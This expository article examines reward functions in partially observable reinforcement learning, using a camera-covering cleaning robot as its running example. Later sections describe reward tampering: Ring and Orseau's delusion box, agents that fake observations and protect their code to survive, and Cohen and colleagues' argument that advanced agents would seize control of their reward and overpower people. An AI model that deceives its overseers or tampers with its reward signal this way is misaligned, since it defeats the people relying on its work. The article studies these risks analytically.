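# Reward functions over observations, histories and hidden states, and whether a correct one exists

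## What a reward function can take as its input

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step and receives a number, the reward, at each step. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a game or a factory controller, and the environment is everything outside the agent that its actions can affect. A reward function is the rule that determines the reward at each step. Designers write it or fit it to data to express what the agent should achieve, and the agent or its training process then searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward.

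When an agent sees its whole environment, the choice of input for the reward function matters little, because the agent's observation is the same as the environment's state. Most real agents see only part of their environment. A robot's camera, for example, can produce the same image from a clean room and from a photograph of one. The designer can define the reward on the image, on the history of everything the robot has done and seen, or on the actual state of the room. These choices can lead to quite different behaviour, and some of them may not allow a correct reward function.

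### The partially observable model

In the simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the full state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action.

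A policy is a rule for choosing the next action. The return is the total reward the agent accumulates by following a policy. It is the plain sum r₀ + r₁ + … + rₖ₋₁ over a fixed number of steps k. For an open-ended task, it is usually the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the total finite. The discounted sum equals the expected plain sum when the run has probability 1 − γ of stopping after each step. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

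A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, keeps all of this and takes away the agent's view of the state. In the version of Kaelbling and colleagues it has six components:

- S, a finite set of hidden states, each a full condition of the world;
- A, a finite set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′) = Pr(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
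- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for action a in state s;
- Ω, a finite set of observations, an observation being what the sensors deliver at one step;
- O(s′, a, o) = Pr(o | s′, a), the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′.

Many papers add the probabilities of the initial state and the discount factor. The goal remains the highest expected return.

When an agent can observe only part of its environment's state, a good policy generally needs to use the history of actions and observations. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot in an office building sometimes perceives a corridor as a corner. If its policy uses only the latest observation, the robot does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, writes the action-observation history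 as hₜ = o₀a₁o₁…aₜoₜ. The policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every such history.

The agent can compress the history into a belief, the probabilities of the possible hidden states given the history and the starting probabilities. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into the new one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

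Kaelbling and colleagues work this through for a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the three non-goal cells. If it tries to move east and does not see the goal, the probabilities that it is in the first, second and fourth cells are 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. If it tries to move east again with the same result, they become 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot can then be fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, even though it made the same uninformative observation both times.

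The policy can only take the history as input, because the agent has no other information. The reward function doesn't have this restriction, and in the definition above its input is a hidden state that the agent never sees.

### A cleaning robot and its camera

For example, a robot might look after one room, see it only through a camera, and choose one of three actions each day. Every morning the room is dirty and the lens is uncovered. Clean makes the room clean with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it dirty, and the camera shows the true result. Cover puts a picture of a clean room over the lens, so the camera shows a clean room while the real one stays dirty. Idle leaves the room dirty, and the camera shows a dirty room. The designer wants the robot to get 1 point for each day that ends with the room clean.

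As a POMDP with one day per step, this needs two hidden states (the room is clean or dirty in the evening) and two observations ("looks clean" and "looks dirty"). Since the room is dirty again by morning, yesterday's state doesn't affect today's. For either s, T(s, Clean, clean) = 0.8 and T(s, Cover, clean) = T(s, Idle, clean) = 0. The problem is that the observation function depends on the action as well as the state: O(dirty, Cover, looks clean) = 1, but O(dirty, Clean, looks clean) = 0.

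The designer's expected value for a day of each action is then:

- Clean: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- Cover: 0
- Idle: 0

No action affects later days, so the best policy is to choose Clean every day. A robot that does this gets an expected 8 points over ten days, while one that only covers the lens or idles gets none.

Even here, the hidden states depend partly on how we choose to describe the environment. For a single day, we could equally say that the morning's dirt is loose with probability 0.8 and stubborn with probability 0.2, and that Clean always removes loose dirt and never removes stubborn dirt. Every history that day has the same probability under both descriptions, so the robot could not learn from experience which is right. Yet the expected reward for Clean is 0.8 in the first description, and 1 or 0, depending on the dirt, in the second. Armstrong proves that, for any finite number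 of turns, every POMDP has a counterpart in which only the initial state is random and which the agent cannot distinguish from the original. His general construction can produce far more states than necessary (488,281,250 for one small environment where 8 would do), but it shows that a reward function over hidden states is always defined relative to a particular model.

### Different functions under one name

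The textbook POMDP has a state-based reward, meaning a reward function whose input is the hidden state. Its exact form varies a little. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) attaches the reward to a transition, R(s, a, s′). This form suits the robot, whose reward is 1 if the room ends the day clean and 0 if it does not. Averaging over the possible s′ gives R(s, a), with the values 0.8, 0 and 0, so the choice between the two forms makes no substantive difference.

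*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) also uses POMDPs with hidden states, but its reward function is r(o). This is an observation-based reward, whose only input is the latest observation. For the robot, it amounts to one number for each of the two images. *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) includes the action as well, with a reward function R(o, a). This matters for the robot because such a function can penalize every day of Cover, however good the image looks.

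A history-based reward takes the whole action-observation history. *Reinforcement Learning using Guided Observability* (2021) uses the letter r for two types of reward on the same page. It introduces the reward function of its POMDP as r(s, a), and a few lines later it maximises a discounted sum of r(hₜ, aₜ). The two can be reconciled. In *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero and Amato (2022) define a "history reward function" as the average of R(s, a) over the hidden states that the history leaves possible, weighted by the current belief, which makes it a belief-based reward. But a designer can also write a history-based reward that isn't such an average, for example one that gives a point for every third clean-looking day in a row.

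"History" can also mean the history of the world, including its hidden states, rather than the agent's own record. Belardinelli, León and Malvone (2022), in *Enabling Markovian Representations under Imperfect Information*, define rewards on whole sequences of hidden states and actions, and treat the ordinary POMDP as the special case where the reward depends only on the last transition. They want to cover instructions such as driving someone home without hitting anything on the way, which no single moment of the journey can satisfy. The agent's own record may not contain enough information to compute such a reward.

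| Input of the reward function | Form | What the function receives after a day of Cover | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | R(s, a) or R(s, a, s′) | Cover; the room is dirty | Kaelbling and colleagues |
| Latest observation | r(o) | "looks clean" | Gasse and colleagues |
| Observation and action | r(o, a) | "looks clean"; Cover | Zhang and Jiang |
| Action-observation history | r(h) or r(h, a) | the robot's full record, ending in Cover and "looks clean" | *Reinforcement Learning using Guided Observability* |
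| Sequence of hidden states and actions | R(s₀, a₁, …, sₙ) | the room's full record, ending in Cover and a dirty room | Belardinelli and colleagues |

Some conversions between these types are harmless. Any observation-based reward is also a history-based one, because the latest observation is part of the history. It also has a state-based equivalent with the same expected return, which averages r(o) over the observations that may follow each hidden state and action. Converting in the opposite direction requires care. Gasse and colleagues say in a footnote that they treat the reward as part of the observation "without loss of generality", to simplify notation. That is fine if the agent's sensors deliver the reward, but otherwise it gives the agent information it did not have. For example, if the cleaning robot receives its true score every evening, it can find out the condition of the room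 with the lens covered.

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, object to observable rewards on this ground. They see a reward as a construct for ranking behaviour, not an intrinsic part of the environment. They add that it is often available while an agent trains in simulation but not once the agent is deployed. Cao and Guo (2007), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes With Reward Information*, start from the same fact and sort POMDPs into four kinds by whether the reward function is known and whether the agent can observe the reward at each step. They point out that the best policy that uses observed rewards does no worse than the best policy without them. Their classification relies on a difference between the reward function and the reward signal, which is the number that the agent or its training process actually receives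 and that the function is meant to produce.

Belardinelli and colleagues give a small example in which a careless conversion to an ordinary POMDP changes the problem. An agent starts in one of two states that look alike, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. It passes through a third state, then chooses which of the first two to end in, and gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the one where it didn't start. Its best policy is to assume it started in the likelier state and end in the other, for an expected reward of 0.7. Converting this to an ordinary POMDP requires adding a label for the previous state, so that the last transition alone determines the reward. If the label also appears in the observations, the agent learns where it started and can get a reward of 1 every time. The two problems give the same reward for every sequence of states, but the original agent can't follow the new problem's optimal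 policy because it can't observe where it started.

### Three meanings of "correct"

People who ask whether a reward function is correct may have any of three properties in mind.

In one sense, a reward function is correct if it agrees with the designer's judgement in every case. The essay *against rewards over observations*, now marked "No longer endorsed", describes an ideal version for a camera, a function that gives each image the grade a moral and intelligent person would give it after long reflection. Even that person could not grade some images. A black image may be good or bad depending on what else is going on, and an image of people dying may be real or a perfect fake. This standard of correctness makes sense only if the input determines the designer's verdict. For the cleaning robot, "looks clean" is worth 1 point after Clean and 0 after Cover, so no single grade for that image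 agrees with the designer on both days. The state-based reward of 1 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one agrees with the designer every day.

In a second sense, a reward function is correct if its optimal policies are ones the designer wants. Correctness in this sense depends on the environment as well as the function. *against rewards over observations* gives the example of a reward that grows with the number of blue pixels in view. If the agent can fill its view with solid blue forever, doing so is a better policy than looking at blue objects, which the reward may seem to encourage. The environment also matters if the robot gets 1 point for each clean-looking image. Without a picture to hang over the lens, Clean earns 0.8 and Idle earns 0, so the function is correct. With the picture, Cover earns 1, so the function is no longer correct, and no other pair of numbers for the two images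 makes Clean the single best action.

A reward function can also give the wrong reward in some cases and still have a good optimal policy. Suppose the designer gives a point for every attempt to clean, successful or not. That function gives the wrong reward on one cleaning day in five, but its only optimal policy is to choose Clean every day, as the designer hoped.

In the third sense, a reward function is correct if a system trained on it ends up behaving well. Training does not necessarily produce an optimal policy. The retraction at the head of *against rewards over observations* compares the reward signal, in many cases, to a learning rate for each piece of data, which sets how strongly that piece changes the system. On that view, much depends on what the system does during training. A robot that never tries Cover while it trains might learn to clean well from the flawed image-based reward.

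Even when R(s, a) is exactly what the designer intended, the training method can be unsound. Baisero and Amato's 2022 paper examines actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) using a second component (the critic) that estimates future return. In simulation, engineers often give the critic the hidden state because more information should help. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent must leave by the good exit rather than the bad one, and only the colour of a beacon shows which is which. The hidden state does not include whether the agent has already looked at the beacon, but an agent that has looked is in a much better position than one in the same state that has not. A state therefore has, in general, no well-defined value for an agent whose actions depend on its history, and the critic's estimates can bias the training. In the experiments, a corrected method reached better policies,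 learned faster, or both.

### Existence, uniqueness and stability

Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes little when the data change little. Otherwise the problem is ill-posed. These conditions, usually credited to Jacques Hadamard, also apply to the search for a correct reward function, but whether they hold depends on what input the function may take and what "correct" means.

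A correct reward function can exist for one kind of input and not for another. Baisero and Amato (2021) study predictive state representations, which replace hidden states with the probabilities of what the agent would observe under each possible course of action. These probabilities are enough to predict every future observation, but Baisero and Amato prove that for some POMDPs no function of them, linear or otherwise, reproduces the reward. In their example, an agent carries loads along a corridor of five cells and earns rewards for loading at one end when empty and unloading at the other when full. Its observations tell it when it is at either end but never whether it has a load. A full agent and an empty one in the same cell therefore have the same probabilities of future observations but can earn different rewards. A reward function that takes the hidden state as input does exist and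 is easy to write. Baisero and Amato found the same problem with predictive state representations in a non-trivial share of the standard POMDPs they took from a public collection.

Uniqueness matters less in some settings than in others. Zhang and Jiang look for functions of future observations and actions that reproduce the values of hidden states. Their equations generally have many solutions because they have far more unknowns than constraints, and any solution serves the purpose. The cleaning robot also has several correct rewards if "correct" refers to optimal policies. One point per clean room, two points per clean room, and one point per attempt at Clean each make Clean the only optimal action. Having several solutions becomes a problem when the available actions change. If the designer adds a slower action that cleans more reliably, the reward for attempts at Clean gives the robot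 no reason to use it.

The problem is more serious when someone has to infer the reward from evidence. *Challenges with Partial Observability of Human Evaluators in Reward Learning* (2024) analyses what people's comparisons reveal about the return they have in mind when they see only part of what the agent did. The ambiguity disappears completely in some of its examples, but in others some remains no matter how many comparisons people give.

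On stability, Baisero and Amato (2021) warn that small errors in the reward may produce large errors in the policy, and that large errors may produce small ones. Both can happen with the robot. Suppose a history-based reward gives 1 point when Clean succeeds, 0 when it fails or the robot idles, and x points for a day of Cover. The designer would set x to 0. Setting it to 0.5 by mistake wouldn't change the policy, because Clean would still earn more on average. But raising x from 0.79 to 0.81 changes the robot's best action from Clean to Cover, which reduces the designer's expected value from 0.8 a day to 0.

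## The case for reward as a signal the agent receives

Whatever inputs a designer chooses for a reward function, a learning agent deals only with the number the function outputs. One long-standing view holds that this number is all the agent needs. The agent's goal is to maximize the total reward it receives, and whoever sends the rewards decides what they stand for. The most complete version of this view is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

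### AIXI and its percepts

At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ = (oₜ, rₜ), which pairs an observation with a reward. After a successful day's cleaning, for example, the robot's percept would be ("looks clean", 1). The environment may have hidden states, but they matter to the agent only through the rewards that reach it. AIXI chooses its next action by this rule:

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵐ⁻ᵗrₘ] · ξ(eₜ…eₘ)

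ξ(eₜ…eₘ) = Σ(ν) w(ν) · ν(eₜ | history, aₜ) · … · ν(eₘ | history, aₘ)

The terms are easiest to follow from the inside out:

- The square bracket holds the discounted sum of the rewards the agent will receive from now until the end of its lifetime, m.
- ν stands for one possible environment, and the sum over ν covers every environment that a computer program can describe. Each ν gives a probability for the next percept, given the history up to that point and the agent's latest action.
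- w(ν) is the weight of that environment. It starts at 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment whose program is ten bits longer therefore starts with 1/1024 of the weight. Bayes' rule then adjusts the weights to fit what the agent has seen.
- Each Σ(e) averages over percepts, which the agent can't choose. Each max(a) assumes that the agent will later take the best action given what it has seen by then.
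- The first arg max picks the action that begins the best plan.

In *Quantum AIXI*, Perrier (2025) puts the sum over environments at the front of the whole expression. The sum belongs inside the maximisations, as above, because the agent has to choose its later actions without knowing which environment it is in.

Suppose the cleaning robot follows this rule, has learned how its room works, and has one day left. If a program sends 1 for each clean-looking image, the robot chooses Cover. If a person inspects the room every evening and sends the true score, it chooses Clean. The robot follows the same rule in both cases and chooses differently only because the signal is set up differently.

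AIXI is optimal in two senses that Perrier takes from Hutter's work. It is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. It is also self-optimising, meaning that if a single policy can approach the best possible reward in every environment in a class, AIXI does so too. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K(ν) for every environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-authored, still treats this kind of universal agent as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. One of several standing criticisms Perrier lists is that AIXI sits outside its environment, as if nothing in the world could alter the agent or the channel that brings its percepts.

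### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is well described as maximising the expected sum of a "received scalar signal". If he is right, a designer can turn any goal for the robot into a series of numbers to send it, which would justify building agents this way.

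*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which goals this holds for. It treats a goal as a ranking of histories, each a finite sequence of observation-action pairs. Because outcomes are uncertain, the ranking also has to cover gambles, such as a 60% chance of one history and a 40% chance of another. The ranking doesn't depend on the environment, which only determines which gambles the agent can bring about. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the gamble over histories it produces ranks at least as high as the other's.

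The hypothesis then requires a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each observation-action pair t. The discount lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from pair to pair, so one formula covers discounted, average and episodic rewards. The return is r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, and ordering policies by its expected value must give the same ranking as the goal.

Four of the paper's five axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

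- Completeness: for any two gambles, the goal ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good. It can't simply have no view.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this stays true when a coin flip might replace either of them with the same third outcome C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

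A ranking satisfies these four axioms if and only if some utility function u on histories has a higher expected value for higher-ranked gambles. This gives a version of Sutton's claim, since the designer can reward each step with the change in utility, u(history with the new step) − u(history). But computing this reward may require remembering the whole history. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom so that the reward can depend only on the latest observation-action pair.

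The axiom, called temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting a pair t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) that doesn't depend on the histories. It is stated without utilities, by requiring two gambles to be equally good under the goal. One gives "t, then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise B. The other gives "t, then B" with the same probability and otherwise A. When γ(t) is 1, both gambles are fair coin flips, and the axiom amounts to indifference about which of the two histories is delayed by a step.

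The proof assigns the empty history a utility of 0, defines r(t) as the utility of the one-step history t, and uses the empty history as B. The axiom then becomes u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), and applying this repeatedly produces the discounted sum. Any reward and discount functions of this form satisfy all five axioms, so the theorem holds in both directions. The ranking fixes γ and fixes r up to a positive scale factor. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs both functions by comparing gambles.

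Some reasonable-sounding goals break the axioms. Suppose the designer wants clean rooms but caps the robot's expected power use at 1 unit a day, and that Clean uses 2 units and Idle none. Clean breaks the cap, so Idle ranks above it. Independence requires this order to stay the same when each option is mixed half and half with Idle, but it reverses. Idle mixed with itself is still Idle, worth 0, while the mixture of Clean and Idle uses 1 unit on average, which meets the cap, and is worth 0.4. Reinforcement learning researchers study such goals as constrained MDPs, and Bowling and colleagues show that these goals can also violate continuity.

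The fifth axiom rules out goals in which the value of an action depends on an earlier one. A designer who wants one day of Clean and one of Idle, in either order, prefers Idle after Clean and Clean after Idle. No γ(t) between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference, so no reward function on single pairs can express this goal. The usual fix is to add the previous action to the reward function's input.

### What the theorem leaves open

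The theorem shows that a suitable reward function exists if the designer's goal satisfies the axioms. It doesn't establish that people's goals satisfy them, and psychologists have documented many ways in which human choices violate the first four. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This is fair, but it still assumes that the goal is rational.

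Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, stress that the link between ranking histories and ranking policies is also a choice. Abel, who also co-authored the earlier paper, had previously looked at rankings of policies directly. In one of his examples, one policy is preferred to another because of what it would do in a state that neither ever reaches. The two produce identical histories, so they must be equally good under Bowling and colleagues' definition. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, object that results connecting preferences and rewards typically rest on Markov assumptions, which don't fit AIXI's setting. Bowling and colleagues do allow any environment, but their fifth axiom still imposes a Markov condition on the reward, which can depend only on the latest pair.

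In partially observable settings, the most important choice is what the histories contain. In the main version of the theorem, they contain the agent's own observations and actions. Abel and Ho conclude that anything the agent wants must be a matter of steering its observable experience. Such a goal is met equally well in any two worlds that give the agent the same record. The cleaning robot avoids this problem only because its record includes when it chose Cover. If a picture had blown over the lens while the robot idled, any reward defined on its own record would be the same as on a day when somebody else had cleaned the room.

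Bowling and colleagues also give a version for a designer who sends rewards to a separate agent. The histories then contain what the designer observes, which may include more than the agent sees. In a POMDP they can contain the hidden states themselves, and the theorem provides a reward r(s, a). So the result doesn't favour observations over states as the input, but it does assume that the agent receives the number the function produces. A designer who watches the room through the robot's own camera gains nothing from the second version, because Cover misleads the designer as well as the agent.

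### Practical merits

The case for a received signal is practical as well as axiomatic. A designer can send rewards without a model of the hidden states, using a game score, a program that checks an image, or a person who presses a button when satisfied with the result. The agent can treat these rewards as data. If the robot cleans for 100 days and averages the rewards it receives, its estimate of the value of Clean will typically be within about 0.04 of the true value, 0.8. It could not make this estimate if the reward depended on the room's condition and was never sent to the robot.

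A reward defined on the latest step also suits the standard algorithms. Abel and Ho point out that it allows dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a long course of action from the next reward and the value of what follows. Bowling and colleagues' proof uses the same recursion. AIXI's optimality results, whatever their practical use, also concern rewards that arrive in percepts.

The agent can receive the signal only while something is sending it. The robot's designer might pay someone to inspect the room for a month but not for ten years.

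### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what a capable agent would do if it could alter the signal, using an imaginary device called a delusion box. The world is split into an inner environment and the box, which sits between that environment and the agent. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other is a small program for the box. The box uses this program to transform the observation from the inner environment, then passes the result to the agent. At the start, the program leaves everything unchanged. Cover gives the cleaning robot a crude box of this kind, which can only turn any image into "looks clean".

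Ring and Orseau considered four agents that plan in the same way as AIXI but value different things.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward in each percept | sets every reward to the maximum, 1 |
| Goal-seeking | reaching a goal, as judged from its observations, preferably soon | produces the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal |
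| Prediction-seeking | predicting its next observation correctly | makes its observations trivially predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out as many possible environments as it can | doesn't use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be its probability that there is one, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would get perfect rewards in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. For a robot that earns 0.8 a day without the box, that threshold is about 0.83.

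The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence. Its utility halves with each step of delay, so if a single fake observation would satisfy the goal and achieving it without the box takes five actions, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/16. This agent has no reward signal, so removing the reward from the percept does not solve the problem if the goal still depends only on observations that the agent can fake.

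The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box because fake observations can't teach it anything about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best basis for a general intelligence. But it resists the box only because it wants something other than what most designers want. As a cleaning robot, it would choose Clean because only that action has an uncertain result. If someone improved the brush so that Clean always worked, it would have no reason to clean.

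Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent either keeps its own program or becomes a "simpleton" that sets every reward to 0. The original agent can get a reward of 1 at every step from the box, so it only needs to protect its code. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can still observe the world while using the box, because it only has to overwrite the reward part of each percept. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can't see threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first reach a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box.

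These arguments concern ideal agents that no one can build, and Ring and Orseau present most of them as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to treat the box as a serious option, and that using it carries no penalty. A robot that had never covered its lens, or that risked a breakdown each time it tried, might never treat covering it as a serious option. The argument does show that an agent of this kind has no objection to the box. By AIXI's definition, rewards from the box are real rewards, so an agent that collects them is doing what its action rule requires.

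### The distant event and the number received

Perhaps a designer could avoid this by building an agent that treats rewards as evidence about its goal. The agent would have to work out what the rewards depend on, and the designer would hope that it settled on clean rooms. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the agent can't determine this from the data. A large reward may mean that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent may equally conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied us, and no observation can refute that.

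For example, suppose a program sends the cleaning robot 1 for each clean-looking image, and the robot has only cleaned or idled so far. The distant hypothesis is that the reward depends on whether the room is clean, and the near hypothesis is that it depends on the image that reaches the sensor. Both fit the record equally well. They disagree only about Cover, for which the distant hypothesis predicts 0 and the near one predicts 1. If the robot tries Cover, it will receive 1, which will refute the distant hypothesis. The same problem arises if an honest inspector sends the score, because the robot can then hypothesize that the reward depends on the inspector's message rather than on the room.

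Whether the robot should run the experiment depends on how long it expects to operate. Suppose it gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and has ten days left. If it tries Cover on the first day and then does whatever works better, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 9 × 0.8) = 8.6 points. Cleaning every day gives 8. With ten days left, the experiment is worth running unless the robot gives the distant hypothesis a probability above about 0.71. With a hundred days left the threshold is about 0.96, and with one day left it is 0.2. An agent that plans far ahead will therefore leave the lens alone only if it starts with a very high probability on the distant hypothesis.

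The full argument of Cohen and colleagues rests on six assumptions, here in plain words:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably has no large built-in bias towards the distant hypothesis over the near one.
4. An experiment to tell the two apart costs little, whichever is true.
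5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game it is possible to win.

The first four lead to an agent that tries to control its own reward. The other two make this disastrous, because the agent could succeed and people could fail to stop it. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen concludes that such an agent, planning over the long term in an unknown environment, would cause everyone to die. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes how this might happen. The agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

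The best-known objection comes from the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who argue that reward shapes an agent during training without necessarily becoming its goal. Cohen addresses it under the first assumption. He argues that an agent that models its environment well will also model where its rewards come from, because producing rewards is part of how the environment works. One commenter on his essay replied that the critics could accept this, and gave the example of a monk who realises that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because he knows it would change what he cares about. Cohen answered that his argument applies to any policy that deliberately pursues reward, whatever its deeper reason. But this makes the pursuit of reward an additional premise, which the six assumptions don't state separately and the critics reject.

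The same commenter accepted that advanced agents may interfere with their rewards but could not see how catastrophe followed without further assumptions. The fifth assumption is also open to doubt. Even Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, which is sympathetic to the argument, concedes that the assumption fails for an AI with a restricted set of actions, though internet access could remove the restriction. The third assumption looks most vulnerable when designers can influence which hypotheses a system favours, but the robot's thresholds suggest how strong that influence would have to be over a long horizon.

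Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to avoid the problem and their concerns about each. The first is myopia, which means planning only a short way ahead. With one day left and even odds between the hypotheses, the robot expects 0.5 from Cover and 0.8 from Clean, so it cleans. But if it becomes more than 80% confident in the near hypothesis, it covers the lens. A risk-averse robot might judge each action by the less favourable hypothesis, which gives 0 for an untried Cover and 0.8 for Clean. That works until the robot learns by accident what the reward for Cover is. Imitation learning copies human behaviour without planning for reward, while quantilization picks at random from the better part of what a trusted policy might do. The fifth approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goal from how people act, so the evidence no longer comes only from a number sent to the agent. Other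 researchers would keep the planning but change what the agent values, for instance by rewarding it for the state it believes the room is in.

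## The case for grading whole histories

One way to change what an agent values is to grade its whole record of actions and observations, instead of each observation as it arrives. The case for this begins with the fact that one camera image can fit many states of the world. Alex Turner's 2019 essay *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want* (also titled *against rewards over observations*) uses this fact to argue that if an agent plans far ahead and sees only part of its world, there may be no reward function on single images whose optimal policy does good things. This is a stronger claim than that a good function is hard to find. Turner's later retraction concerns the role of reward in training and doesn't affect this point.

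### A proof with two images

The cleaning robot provides a case in which no good function exists. Suppose the designer pays x for an image that looks clean and y for one that looks dirty. The expected rewards for one day are:

- Cover: x
- Idle: y
- Clean: 0.8x + 0.2y

The reward for Clean is a weighted average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. Cover is the best action if x is larger than y, and Idle is the best if y is larger. If x and y are equal, all three actions tie. Clean is therefore never the only best action.

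Turner thinks his argument still holds if the designer grades the last n observations together, unless n is enormous. (Programs that learn to play Atari games often receive the last four frames together.) For the cleaning robot, no n is large enough. Suppose that every morning the robot tosses a biased coin, then covers the lens with probability 0.8 and idles with probability 0.2. The camera then shows a clean-looking room with probability 0.8 each day, independently of the other days, just as it does when the robot cleans every day. Under both policies, a particular sequence of ten images with k clean-looking ones has probability 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ, so any function of the image record has the same expected value for both. But over ten days the designer values the coin-tossing policy at 0 and the cleaning policy at 8.

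The robot can usually do better than toss a coin. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten images, and the robot can produce any of them with certainty by covering and idling on the right days, including whichever sequence earns the most reward. A robot that cleans every day gives every sequence some probability, so it can match this score only if all 1,024 sequences earn the same. The robot can also match more complicated policies by tossing the coin whenever they would have it clean. So whatever function of the images the designer picks, at least one of the best policies never cleans the room.

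Turner expects the problem to ease when observations are rich, and a small change to the example supports him. The proof depends on the picture being a perfect fake, so suppose instead that on one covered day in ten it slips and the camera records its edge. The designer could give a reward of 1 for a clean-looking image, 0 for a dirty one and −2 for one that shows an edge. Cover would then average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 a day, less than the 0.8 from Clean.

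He also exempts methods in which people grade whole sequences of observations rather than single ones. These methods allow a wider range of optimal behaviour. But a person who watches only the robot's video can only base grades on some function of the images, so in this room the proof applies to those grades too.

### What the actions add

The image record fails because it leaves out what the robot did. Suppose the reward function also receives the action, and the reward is 1 for a day of Clean that ends with a clean-looking image and 0 for any other day. Clean then averages 0.8, while Cover, Idle and the coin-tossing robot all get 0. This reward matches the designer's judgment every day.

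This solution relies on knowing that the camera shows the real room after Clean and a picture of a room after Cover, which isn't in the record. A designer who didn't know what Cover does couldn't tell which clean-looking days deserve a point.

The latest action and image are enough here only because the lens is uncovered every morning. Suppose instead that the picture stays up permanently once the robot hangs it. The camera then shows a clean room every day, even when the robot tries to clean and fails. If the robot covers the lens on the first day and cleans on the other nine, the function above gives it 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 points. A robot that never covers the lens and cleans on all ten days gets 8. The real value of the first policy is only 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, so the function now rewards the robot for hiding the room from its designer.

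A history-based reward can correct this. It gives the same rewards as before until the robot first covers the lens, and from then on it gives 0.8 for each day of Clean, whatever the camera shows. Covering the lens first now yields a total reward of 7.2, and cleaning every day is again the best policy.

The same method works in any POMDP that the designer knows. The designer assigns each history its belief-based reward, and averaging these rewards over all the histories a policy might produce gives the policy's expected state-based reward. So if a correct state-based reward exists, there is also a history-based one with the same expected return for every policy. The coin proof shows that this isn't true of reward functions that receive only observations.

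### Utility functions on interaction histories

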